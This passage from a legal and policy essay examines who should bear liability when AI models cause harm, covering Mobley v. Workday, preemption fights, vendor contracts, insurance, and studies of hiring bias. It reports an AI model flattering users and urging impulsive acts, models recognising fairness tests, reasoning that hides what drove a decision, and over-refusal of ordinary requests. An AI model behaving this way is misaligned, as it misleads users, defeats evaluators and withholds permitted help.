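She bases her argument on the litigation over online marketplaces. In 2020 a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that another company had sold on its site. Amazon had not made the battery, but it controlled the sale and could press sellers to supply safer goods. A model developer is in a similar position if thousands of products depend on its model, and it has more direct control than Amazon because it can change the model itself. On this argument, judges should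 look at who can prevent the harm and give less weight to whether software resembles a physical product.

Not every court has accepted the marketplace argument. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Amazon was not the seller of other companies' goods because it never owned them. A judge who reads product liability law that narrowly may also exclude a company that only rents out access to a model.

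The component rule is a more serious obstacle because it protects a developer that supplied a sound model and took no part in the vendor's design, even if that developer could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For Sharkey's approach to work, courts would have to find more models defective in themselves or interpret participation broadly, as Conway did. The design test compares costs only between a product and a safer version of the same product. Like the Learned Hand test, it gives a court no ground for preferring the developer's more cost-effective fix in the hiring example.

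Hilbert proposes dividing liability according to the choices each party made, from the goal set in training to the deployer's instructions, and how specific and foreseeable the effects of those choices were. This could help a court divide fault, but Hilbert acknowledges that how to set each company's share remains unresolved when many companies build one system. A choice that contributes greatly to a harm also may not be the cheapest one to change.

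When a general-purpose model's answer injures someone, the jury sees that person but not the many people whom similar answers helped, so it may favor a model that refuses medical questions altogether. For a related reason, the Restatement is more lenient with prescription drugs, whose design is defective only if informed doctors would not prescribe them to any group of patients. Courts could weigh a model's benefits in a similar way, but if they copied the drug rule exactly, almost no useful model would be defective.

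Sharkey's argument is strongest for serious physical injuries caused by a defect that many products share, because the claims are large enough to pay for experts and one repair helps everyone who uses the products. It offers little to a rejected job applicant, because product liability compensates people for injury and property damage, not for missing out on a job.

### The pharmacy's assistant

In the United States, as in Europe, it is unclear whether product liability covers the assistant that tells a customer to combine two dangerous medicines, because the harm comes through information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about mushrooms. The court distinguished the ideas in a book from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software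 might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce. The customer would argue that the assistant is a tool for checking medicines rather than a book about them, which seems the better view if the vendor sold it for that purpose.

A California suit against OpenAI may test the point. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license. OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot, so the case is unlikely to show how a court would divide fault between a developer and a vendor.

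If the pharmacy's assistant is a product, the vendor is the obvious defendant. An expert can explain an alternative design, such as a check against a drug database, and estimate its cost. The model developer's liability depends more on its own role in the assistant.

| What the model developer did | Likely result under the component rule |
|---|---|
| Supplied a sound model, which the vendor used without a necessary check | Not liable |
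| Answered the vendor's technical questions about that model | Probably not liable on that ground alone |
| Helped the vendor design the assistant and agreed to leave out the check | Probably liable |
| Supplied a model that confuses the two medicines in any product | Liable if a court finds the model itself defective |

The pharmacy would mostly face a negligence claim. California's Supreme Court held in 1985 that a pharmacy is not strictly liable for the prescription drugs it dispenses, because it mainly provides a service, and a court might reason similarly about a pharmacy's chatbot. In many states the jury can assign a share of fault to the pharmacy, which gives the pharmacy a reason to act on complaints and pass difficult questions to a pharmacist.

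When a court applies the American design test to a model developer, the test can give the developer a stronger incentive to make its model safer than strict liability would. Suppose, using the invented figures from the European example in dollars, that assistants built on one model cause $2 million of injuries a year, the developer can prevent half of them for $200,000, and victims recover half of their losses. If the developer bears 30% of the awards, it pays $300,000. Under strict liability, the repair saves half of that, $150,000, which is less than it costs. Under the design test, the repair may make the model reasonably safe and so end the developer's liability, which would save the full $300,000. If the component rule protects the developer from the start, the repair saves it nothing.

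### *Mobley* and the hiring tool

Rejected applicants have to rely on discrimination law, which applies mainly to employers. *Mobley v. Workday* extends it to a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in the Northern District of California.

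Federal discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents. On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated hiring tasks, such as rejecting candidates, to its software. Otherwise, she reasoned, companies could escape liability by handing decisions to another company's AI. She let Mobley pursue his claim that the tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they disproportionately screened out protected groups, even if nobody intended it. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency (Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024)). The law firm Seyfarth highlights her distinction between Workday and the maker of a spreadsheet or email program, to which employers delegate no responsibility.

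No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone, although Hilbert writes that the company "was held liable" in this case. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which lets applicants join one case. Workday objected that its tools affected applicants differently between employers. Lin answered that the use of Workday's recommendation system was a single policy that all the applicants could challenge, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. About 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software, according to court filings reported by Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

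Workday then argued that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive, but Judge Lin rejected it. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, dates her order to 6 March 2026 and thinks it changed little. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, but the age claims could still fail on a later appeal.

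Her ruling of 22 June 2026 widened the case. Applicants outside California can sue under that state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there, and Workday must answer a claim that its software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the collective, which by then had more than 15,000 members. Mills reports that the hearing is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

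Whether applicants can sue collectively affects a vendor's incentive to fix its tool. In the hiring example, the vendor's twenty customers cause $400,000 of harm a year, and the vendor can halve it for $100,000. If a collective action recovers 60% of the harm, all from the vendor, the vendor pays $240,000 without the fix and $120,000 with it, so the fix saves more than it costs. If applicants have to sue one by one and recover only 10%, the fix saves the vendor $20,000, which is less than it costs.

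Applicants also need evidence. A judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Such a ruling may encourage vendors to test their tools, since the results are less likely to be used against them, but it also lets vendors withhold evidence of bias from the people affected.

Employers remain liable for their own hiring even when the bias comes from a vendor's tool, so under the agency theory an applicant can sue both the employer and the vendor. The theory probably does not extend to the model developer. In the hiring example, employers delegate the screening to the vendor, which licenses a model. The developer could compare itself to the maker of the spreadsheet program, and an applicant could reply that the model ranks people, which a spreadsheet does not do. But Lin's test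 depends on what employers have delegated and to whom, and most employers in the example have no dealings with the developer.

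## Regulate the use and leave the rest to contract

In *Mobley*, a court applied decades-old discrimination statutes to hiring software. Some investors and federal officials think the law should usually work this way. They want governments to punish harmful uses of AI, mostly under existing rules, and to place few duties on the companies that develop it. Those companies and their customers would divide the remaining risk by contract.

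### The investors' case

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups, makes this case in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which calls regulating development a "bank shot". The firm argues that prosecuting people who commit fraud is a more sensible way to prevent it than making everyone who builds a useful tool assess how a criminal might misuse it. Existing law covers fraud, discrimination, deceptive business practices and negligence, whether or not the wrongdoer used AI. In its recommendations for a national AI plan, a16z compares AI to computers. The law prohibits using a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one.

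The firm also worries that audits and impact assessments hurt competition, because they take time and money that a large company can spare more easily than a startup. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* adds that laws aimed only at development don't help enforce existing consumer protection rules. The firm has a financial interest in light regulation, though it replies that its funds last ten to twenty years and would do worse if the public stopped trusting AI.

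The guide accepts the principle of the least-cost avoider and concedes that a user can't change a model's weights, but it objects that the changes a developer could make are often too broad. Suppose a chatbot refuses to produce illegal content but sometimes produces it after repeated manipulation. To bring that risk close to zero, the developer might have to make the chatbot refuse whole subjects or give everyone vaguer answers. The firm therefore wants courts to presume that users are liable for the outputs they prompt, unless the developer is clearly at fault, for example for designing the product for wrongdoing.

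This argument is good when people set out to break the law. The incentive test should count lost usefulness against a precaution, and that loss may well exceed the harm prevented. The argument is much weaker for the biased hiring tool. The employer asked for something lawful, and would find the model more useful if it ranked equally good résumés equally. Yet the presumption could still leave the employer with the loss, since nobody designed the model to discriminate. No company then has a reason to prevent the harm unless a contract passes the loss back up the chain.

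Some of the firm's other proposals would also reduce what a developer stands to lose. It wants proportionate liability instead of joint and several liability, and asks legislators to consider caps on damages and a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release.

### Duties on deployers alone, or on each company for its part

Most supporters of this approach still want developers to have some duties. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* includes a national standard for model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber risks. The firm could also accept a statutory duty of care limited to harms that a developer could reasonably have anticipated and had meaningfully contributed to. Business witnesses in Colorado took a position closer to shared duties, telling senators that developers and deployers each wanted to be responsible for the parts they control.

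The Trump administration comes closer to wanting duties on deployers alone, at least in state law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It also opposes creating any new federal body to write AI rules. States could still enforce general laws, such as fraud and consumer protection laws, against both developers and users.

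It is unclear how this would apply to the hiring tool. The developer would argue that Colorado could not make it pay for the employer's discrimination, which is a third party's unlawful conduct. An applicant would argue that the developer was paying for its own fault, since the bias came from its model. It is also possible that "penalize" covers fines but not damages.

The framework would also limit states that follow the advice to regulate use. It asks Congress to stop states from unduly burdening people who use AI for something they could lawfully do without it. Employers can lawfully choose between applicants without AI, so they could argue that Colorado's notices and human reviews are an undue burden.

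Governments are already using general laws against AI companies. On 14 October 2026, attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they accuse the company of breaking laws on unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe. The suits support the claim that existing laws can deal with AI, but the states are suing a model developer over its own conduct.

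This approach also needs agencies to enforce those laws. The a16z guide says these agencies need staff with technical expertise, and that without enough capacity the rules become "paper tigers". In November 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Colorado, by contrast, funded less than half of one staff position for its new Act.

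### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a statute. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling the attorney general to form a separate AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to any state with "onerous" AI rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The Justice Department, which joined xAI's case against Colorado, has also supported the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" AI (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify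 ban*, 2026).

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, the privacy group that had called Colorado's draft rules too weak, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Its director, Alan Butler, had said that the president has no such authority either. None of these measures is a statute, so Colorado's 2026 Act remains law unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

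Two proposals in Congress would combine preemption with new federal duties. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers of such models would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and be audited yearly. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill keeps general laws and state rules on deployers and users. The vendor's duty to document a hiring tool in Colorado would probably survive as well, because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

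In November, Trahan proposed a weaker form of preemption that would leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's sponsors are rewriting it to protect stronger state rules.

Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would override state AI laws but put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed it, developers could have more duties than they do under Colorado's 2026 Act.

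### What the standard contracts say

If the law holds the employer responsible, the employer will want the vendor to cover discrimination awards, and the vendor will want the same promise from the model developer. Standard AI contracts rarely offer that much coverage. Colorado's ban on indemnities also voids the vendor's promise to the employer for claims under the state's own discrimination laws.

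The vendor's promises to its customers are often narrow. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* describes indemnities that apply only if the customer has followed the product's instructions exactly. Some contracts instead make the customer indemnify the vendor when the customer's use of AI breaks the law, infringes copyright or violates the vendor's policies. Vendors usually disclaim or cap their liability for indirect losses without giving customers a similar limit. A customer can often get a higher cap on the vendor's liability by buying a more expensive enterprise plan.

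*What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms*, by TermScout, a company that reviews and certifies contracts, says the typical vendor disclaims nearly all warranties and limits its liability to the subscription fees. *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines*, from the website State of AI, credits TermScout with finding that 33% of AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims and 17% promise that the product complies with regulations. These two figures are only a rough guide because they are second-hand and TermScout benefits when buyers worry about their contracts.

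If the figures are about right, the most common protection is an indemnity against copyright claims. It would not cover a rejected applicant's claim against the employer, or a claim against the pharmacy by a customer who took the wrong medicine. A promise of regulatory compliance would be more useful to the employer, but fewer vendors make it.

AI customers also seem to accept worse data terms than buyers of other products. According to Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, TermScout found that 92% of AI contracts let the vendor use customers' data for more than providing the service, compared with a market average of 63%. That could reflect weak bargaining power, though some customers may not mind.

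### How a low cap removes the reason to repair

When a company agrees to cover its customers' losses up to a cap, the size of the cap matters. In the hiring example, suppose the employers are liable for the full $2 million, and each of the five vendors has promised to cover its own customers' losses. The model developer has promised to reimburse each vendor up to a cap. Each vendor's customers cause $400,000 of harm a year, which would fall to $80,000 if the developer spent $300,000 on repairing the model.

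| Cap per vendor | Developer pays without the repair | Developer pays after the repair | What the repair saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| No cap | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |

If each vendor pays the developer $40,000 a year in fees and the cap equals those fees, the developer pays the same amount toward the loss with or without the repair. It bears 10% of the loss but has no financial reason to reduce it. The repair saves the developer money only if the cap exceeds $140,000 per vendor, or three and a half years of fees.

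A liability cap in the contract does not bind the applicant, who never signed it. If the applicant can sue the developer directly, as some product liability claimants can, the developer may have to pay more than the cap. But when the law holds only the employer liable, the developer bears any of the loss only through its contract with the employer.

### Whether deployers can bargain for more

Companies can bargain sensibly over risk only if each side knows what it is agreeing to. *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), a post on the legal blog Legal Evolution, argues that both sides need reasonable access to information about which liability terms are usual. A large company's lawyers negotiate such contracts regularly, but a small employer may do it only once. The terms also change quickly. Legal Evolution published a review that used software to analyze the leading language-model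 providers' commercial terms, and some of the terms had changed by the time it was published.

Besides knowing the usual terms, the employer needs to know how likely the tool is to discriminate, and few employers could put a price on that risk. An employer sees only its own applicants, and a model update can change the rankings after the employer has signed. TermScout warns that new training data can introduce a bias that affects whether the buyer complies with the law.

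Vendors also have few suppliers to choose from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If all three offer similar caps, a vendor can't get much by threatening to leave.

Defenders of contract can reply that large buyers do negotiate, and that their demands improve the terms for everyone else. TermScout says sophisticated buyers obtain specific commitments, such as testing for bias before deployment. Some terms seem to be spreading. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts*, a July 2026 guide from the contract-software company Thoughtriver, lists audit rights and notice of incidents among the clauses that are becoming standard.

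Small customers can benefit from those clauses even when their own contracts lack them. If a large bank makes a vendor test and correct its hiring tool, the vendor will probably sell the corrected version to everyone. A higher liability cap, however, helps only the bank that negotiated it.

But Thoughtriver lists accuracy warranties, liability for false outputs and copyright indemnities as still in dispute, and these are the clauses that decide who pays when something goes wrong. The clauses that are spreading give customers information, which helps an employer avoid a bad tool or stop using one. That information gives the model developer little reason to fix the model unless the developer risks losing sales.

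For high-stakes uses, Stanford Law School suggests warranties with remedies that include retraining the model, which is close to what the hiring example requires. Vendors object that AI outputs are probabilistic, so a rigid promise of accuracy is hard to enforce. That objection is reasonable for a single answer, but a bias across thousands of rankings can be measured. The bigger difficulty is that a vendor that licenses its model from a developer cannot promise to retrain it unless the developer has agreed to do so.

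### Whether insurers could demand safer models

Insurance could make up for some of the knowledge and resources that deployers lack. An insurer that covers many employers sees far more claims than any one of them and can afford to test the tools they use. It can then charge employers more if they use a tool that discriminates.

In the hiring example, each employer's expected harm is $20,000 a year with the biased model and $4,000 with the repaired one. If all that harm led to awards, an insurer could charge $16,000 less to cover the repaired model, leaving aside its own costs and profit. The repair costs only $3,000 per employer, so employers would have good reason to pay extra for a tool that included it. They would lose that reason if less than 18.75% of the harm led to awards, because the premium would then fall by less than the cost of the repair.

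Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues want insurers to do something similar for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Past claims are a poor guide to such a fast-changing technology, so they propose basing premiums on test results. They believe insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business. The co-authors, who include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, do not all endorse every claim.

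Most insurance currently does little to reward safer AI. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from AI agents sits in ordinary policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. A deployer with such a policy may be covered, but it pays the same premium for a good model as for a bad one. Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed it adequately, but in another, only one business in five reported mature governance for autonomous agents.

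Insurers have begun to exclude AI from existing policies, and the first policies written specifically for AI are inconsistent. An exclusion puts the loss back on the deployer and so restores the deployer's incentive to be careful. But the deployer also loses the insurer's help in choosing a safer tool, and a small deployer may be unable to pay its victims.

Dependence on a few models makes this harder. Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude risks of this kind that they cannot yet insure, such as losses caused by a model provider's failure. That is prudent for an insurer, but if the exclusion covered a biased model, the premium would no longer depend on the bias, and the employer would get no discount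 for choosing a repaired model.

An insurer could put more direct pressure on the model developer by insuring it. Trout and colleagues suggest that the developers of the most advanced models form a mutual, an insurer owned by its members. Each developer would have a reason to care how safely the others worked, because it would help pay for their accidents. But the proposal is for catastrophes, such as an attack with biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure. A developer would still have no reason to buy cover for claims by job applicants or pharmacy customers unless it expected such claims to succeed.

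## Which company can change what the model does?

The case for making a model developer pay depends on whether it can fix a fault better than the companies that use its model. One assumption in the hiring example was that the developer could remove most of a bias at its source, while a vendor could remove only half. Experiments on hiring support this for some biases, but they also show that vendors and employers can cause or remove bias without changing the model. The developer can do very little about other faults, such as an employer using a tool for a purpose it doesn't suit.

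### What each company controls

The model developer chooses the training data, trains the weights and sets the model's default behavior, such as how readily it contradicts a user. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also update the model for every customer or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues note that model improvements increasingly come from post-training, the techniques developers apply after a model's initial training.

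The vendor writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. It can filter the model's inputs and outputs, and it can make the system look up facts in a trusted source before answering (retrieval). It can fine-tune the model if it has the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. It can also test its product for the particular purpose the product is sold for.

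The deployer chooses the task and sets thresholds, such as the score an applicant needs to get an interview. It supplies local data, including the job advertisement, and decides how much of the output its staff review. It can also stop using the system.

| Fault | Most effective remedy | Who can usually apply it best | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking | Retrain the model or edit it internally | Model developer | Vendor, if the bias comes from names, instructions or its own fine-tuning, or if it holds the weights |
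| False statements | Check answers against a trusted source | Vendor | Model developer, if people ask about so many subjects that no single source would do |
| Excessive agreement with users | Withdraw or retrain the model | Model developer | Vendor, if its own instructions tell the model to please customers |
| Unsafe advice | Block or check answers on dangerous subjects | Vendor | Deployer, if the question needs a professional |
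| Use outside the intended purpose | Stop the use | Deployer | Vendor, if it knows the use is common and can block it |

The evidence is strongest for biased ranking and excessive agreement. The rows on false statements and unsafe advice rest on a simpler argument. The vendor of a pharmacy assistant can add a check against a drug database. The model developer would have to make the model reliable on medicines in every product and every kind of conversation to achieve the same result. The developer's work still helps, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes that the check has to catch.

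### Telling a model not to discriminate

The easiest way for a vendor to address bias is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this works. They gave language models 111 résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

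With simple prompts, the instructions brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero. The gaps came back when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black applicants. With a description of Meta, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points.

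When bias appeared, it always favored Black over White applicants and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A vendor that tested only the prompt without that limit would have thought it had solved the problem.

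Karvonen and Marks compared these instructions with a change inside the model. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged those numbers for each group, and used the difference between the averages to find the direction in which the model encodes race or gender. They then moved each representation to the midpoint along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*,

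where *v* is the original list of numbers, *u* is the direction, scaled to length one, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it. After the change, applicants from both groups have the same value along that direction.

They made this edit to four open-weight models. The remaining gap was typically below 1 point and always below 2.5, even with the realistic prompts. The edit also worked when a résumé had no name but mentioned a historically Black college. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

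A fall from 11 points to 2.5 is a 77% reduction, close to the 80% that the hiring example assumed for the model developer. But the edits required access to the model's weights, which developers are not the only ones to have. Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Marks, who works at Anthropic, edited models that Google and Mistral had trained. A vendor could do the same if it had a copy of the weights, but not if it used GPT-4o or Claude through an online service.

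The edit also deals only with characteristics someone thought to look for, here two races and two genders. Looking inside the model may help find others. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that tests of a model's behavior often underestimate the distinctions it makes internally, and that changing how a model represents expertise changes its hiring decisions.

### Tests on newer models

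In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested an anti-bias instruction on five models with Japanese résumés. Without the instruction, the models scored women 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than men with otherwise identical résumés. Telling the models to disregard names and gender reduced the gap to 0.14 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

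Bias has also changed from one generation of models to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White candidates by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored Black candidates by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favored White candidates. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the pattern, but they did not test this directly.

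Two later studies also found little bias in recent models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave applicants.

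These results suggest that developers have reduced the bias that names trigger. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, without the company details that brought bias back in the 2025 experiment. Their models also recognized many of the tests, usually describing the request as a check for fairness when the candidates differed only in name. This recognition does not explain the whole result, because there was still no detectable gap when the researchers disguised the comparison and the models rarely gave that description unprompted.

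A different problem is that a model's scores can vary randomly from run to run. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same 572 résumés through each model seven times and averaged the scores to make a reference shortlist of five for each job. In a typical run, about 30% of that shortlist dropped out with GPT-6 Luna and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol, partly because of ties. This much random variation can hide a small bias, and an applicant can miss an interview just because of when the employer ran the tool. The vendor can reduce the problem without the model developer's help by scoring each applicant several times and averaging the results.

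### How the developer's training creates bias

Comparisons of models before and after post-training give the clearest evidence that some biases start with the developer. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models tested both before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disability more than doubled.

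*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open-weight models before and after post-training, using synthetic candidates for 76 occupations. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten. In the Olmo models, the researchers traced it to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a developer trains a model on example answers.

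The disability penalty may come partly from the training data, which vendors usually cannot inspect. Wang and colleagues examined part of the post-training data for Olmo 3, whose developer publishes it. Examples supporting equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those supporting gender equality and 40% less common than those supporting racial equality. This imbalance is a plausible cause of the penalty, but only retraining the model on different examples could confirm it.

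The developer can't simply skip post-training. Without it, the models in both studies were poor at picking out qualified candidates, and the stage that increased Olmo's age bias also improved its choices the most. To repair the model, the developer therefore has to change the training while keeping the model useful, which may be harder than the single yearly cost in the hiring example suggests.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

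In 2025 OpenAI showed how quickly a developer can reverse a fault in a model it runs itself. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company recognized that this could be a safety problem, including for users' mental health.

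OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o on 28 April. By the next day it had done so for all free users and planned to do the same for paying users, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, and no vendor or employer could have corrected the model for all of them.

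The same control had let OpenAI create the fault. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

A rollback helps only if an earlier version lacks the fault. If every version of a model ranks older applicants lower, the developer must retrain or edit the model. Somebody also has to notice the fault. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in their own conversations, but a rejected applicant sees neither the ranking nor the other résumés.

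### What vendors and employers can change from outside

In the Japanese experiment, removing names cut the advantage for women by about 97%, far more than the anti-bias instruction did. This is unsurprising, since the name was the only difference between the paired résumés, but it shows that a simple filter can be enough when the bias comes from names. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a marker had replaced the name, which Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute to the model's content safety filter.

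Real résumés contain other clues to ethnicity and gender, such as languages, hobbies, clubs and volunteering. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) added these details to 100 nameless résumés written for jobs in Singapore, producing 4,000 variants. Language models could infer ethnicity and gender from them with high accuracy. The 18 models in the hiring tests tended to favor résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for a reason did not reliably reduce the gap between groups, and on average slightly widened it.

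Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, so their study does not measure how often real applicants suffer. But it does show that filtering has limits. A vendor could filter out hobbies as well as names, but an employer may need to know which languages an applicant speaks.

The vendor's instructions can also affect what the model does. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and some descriptive wording, and the estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male ones. When the researchers kept the descriptive wording the same, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

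An employer can change the outcome without knowing it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of a job advertisement strongly affected bias. Inclusive language helped non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit hurt them. In Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, having their résumé listed first helped candidates about as much as any demographic difference did, or more. A vendor can easily deal with that by shuffling the résumés.

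This is the best evidence against holding only the model developer responsible. The same model can be fair in one product and biased in another, and the developer may never see the prompt that causes the difference. However, a company that influences a bias can't necessarily control it. An employer that rewrites its job advertisement has no reason to expect the new wording to change which groups get interviews. The vendor is better able to control the bias because it can test the finished tool with real advertisements and its own instructions.

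Vendors can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it. They use the same technique that produced the age bias in Olmo, so a vendor's own examples could introduce or reduce a bias. Fine-tuning can also weaken behavior that the developer trained into the model, including safeguards, even if the vendor does not intend this. The vendor is usually the best company to fix a fault that its fine-tuning causes, since it chose the examples and can return to the original model. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the developer can also test the result before the vendor uses it.

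### What human reviewers can catch

Human review is the deployer's main safeguard, but it works only if the reviewer can recognize a mistake. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that staff will stop using their own judgment and approve whatever the system suggests. They think the deployer should prevent this through training and internal procedures.

Even careful reviewers would have struggled to spot the bias in some of the decisions in the 2025 experiment. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a reviewer would have read a plausible account of the applicant's experience and had no reason to object. Finding the bias requires comparing the decisions for the same résumé under different names.

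Reviewers have biases too. Wang and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications.

| Group | Positive responses from human employers | Selection by models after post-training |
|---|---|---|
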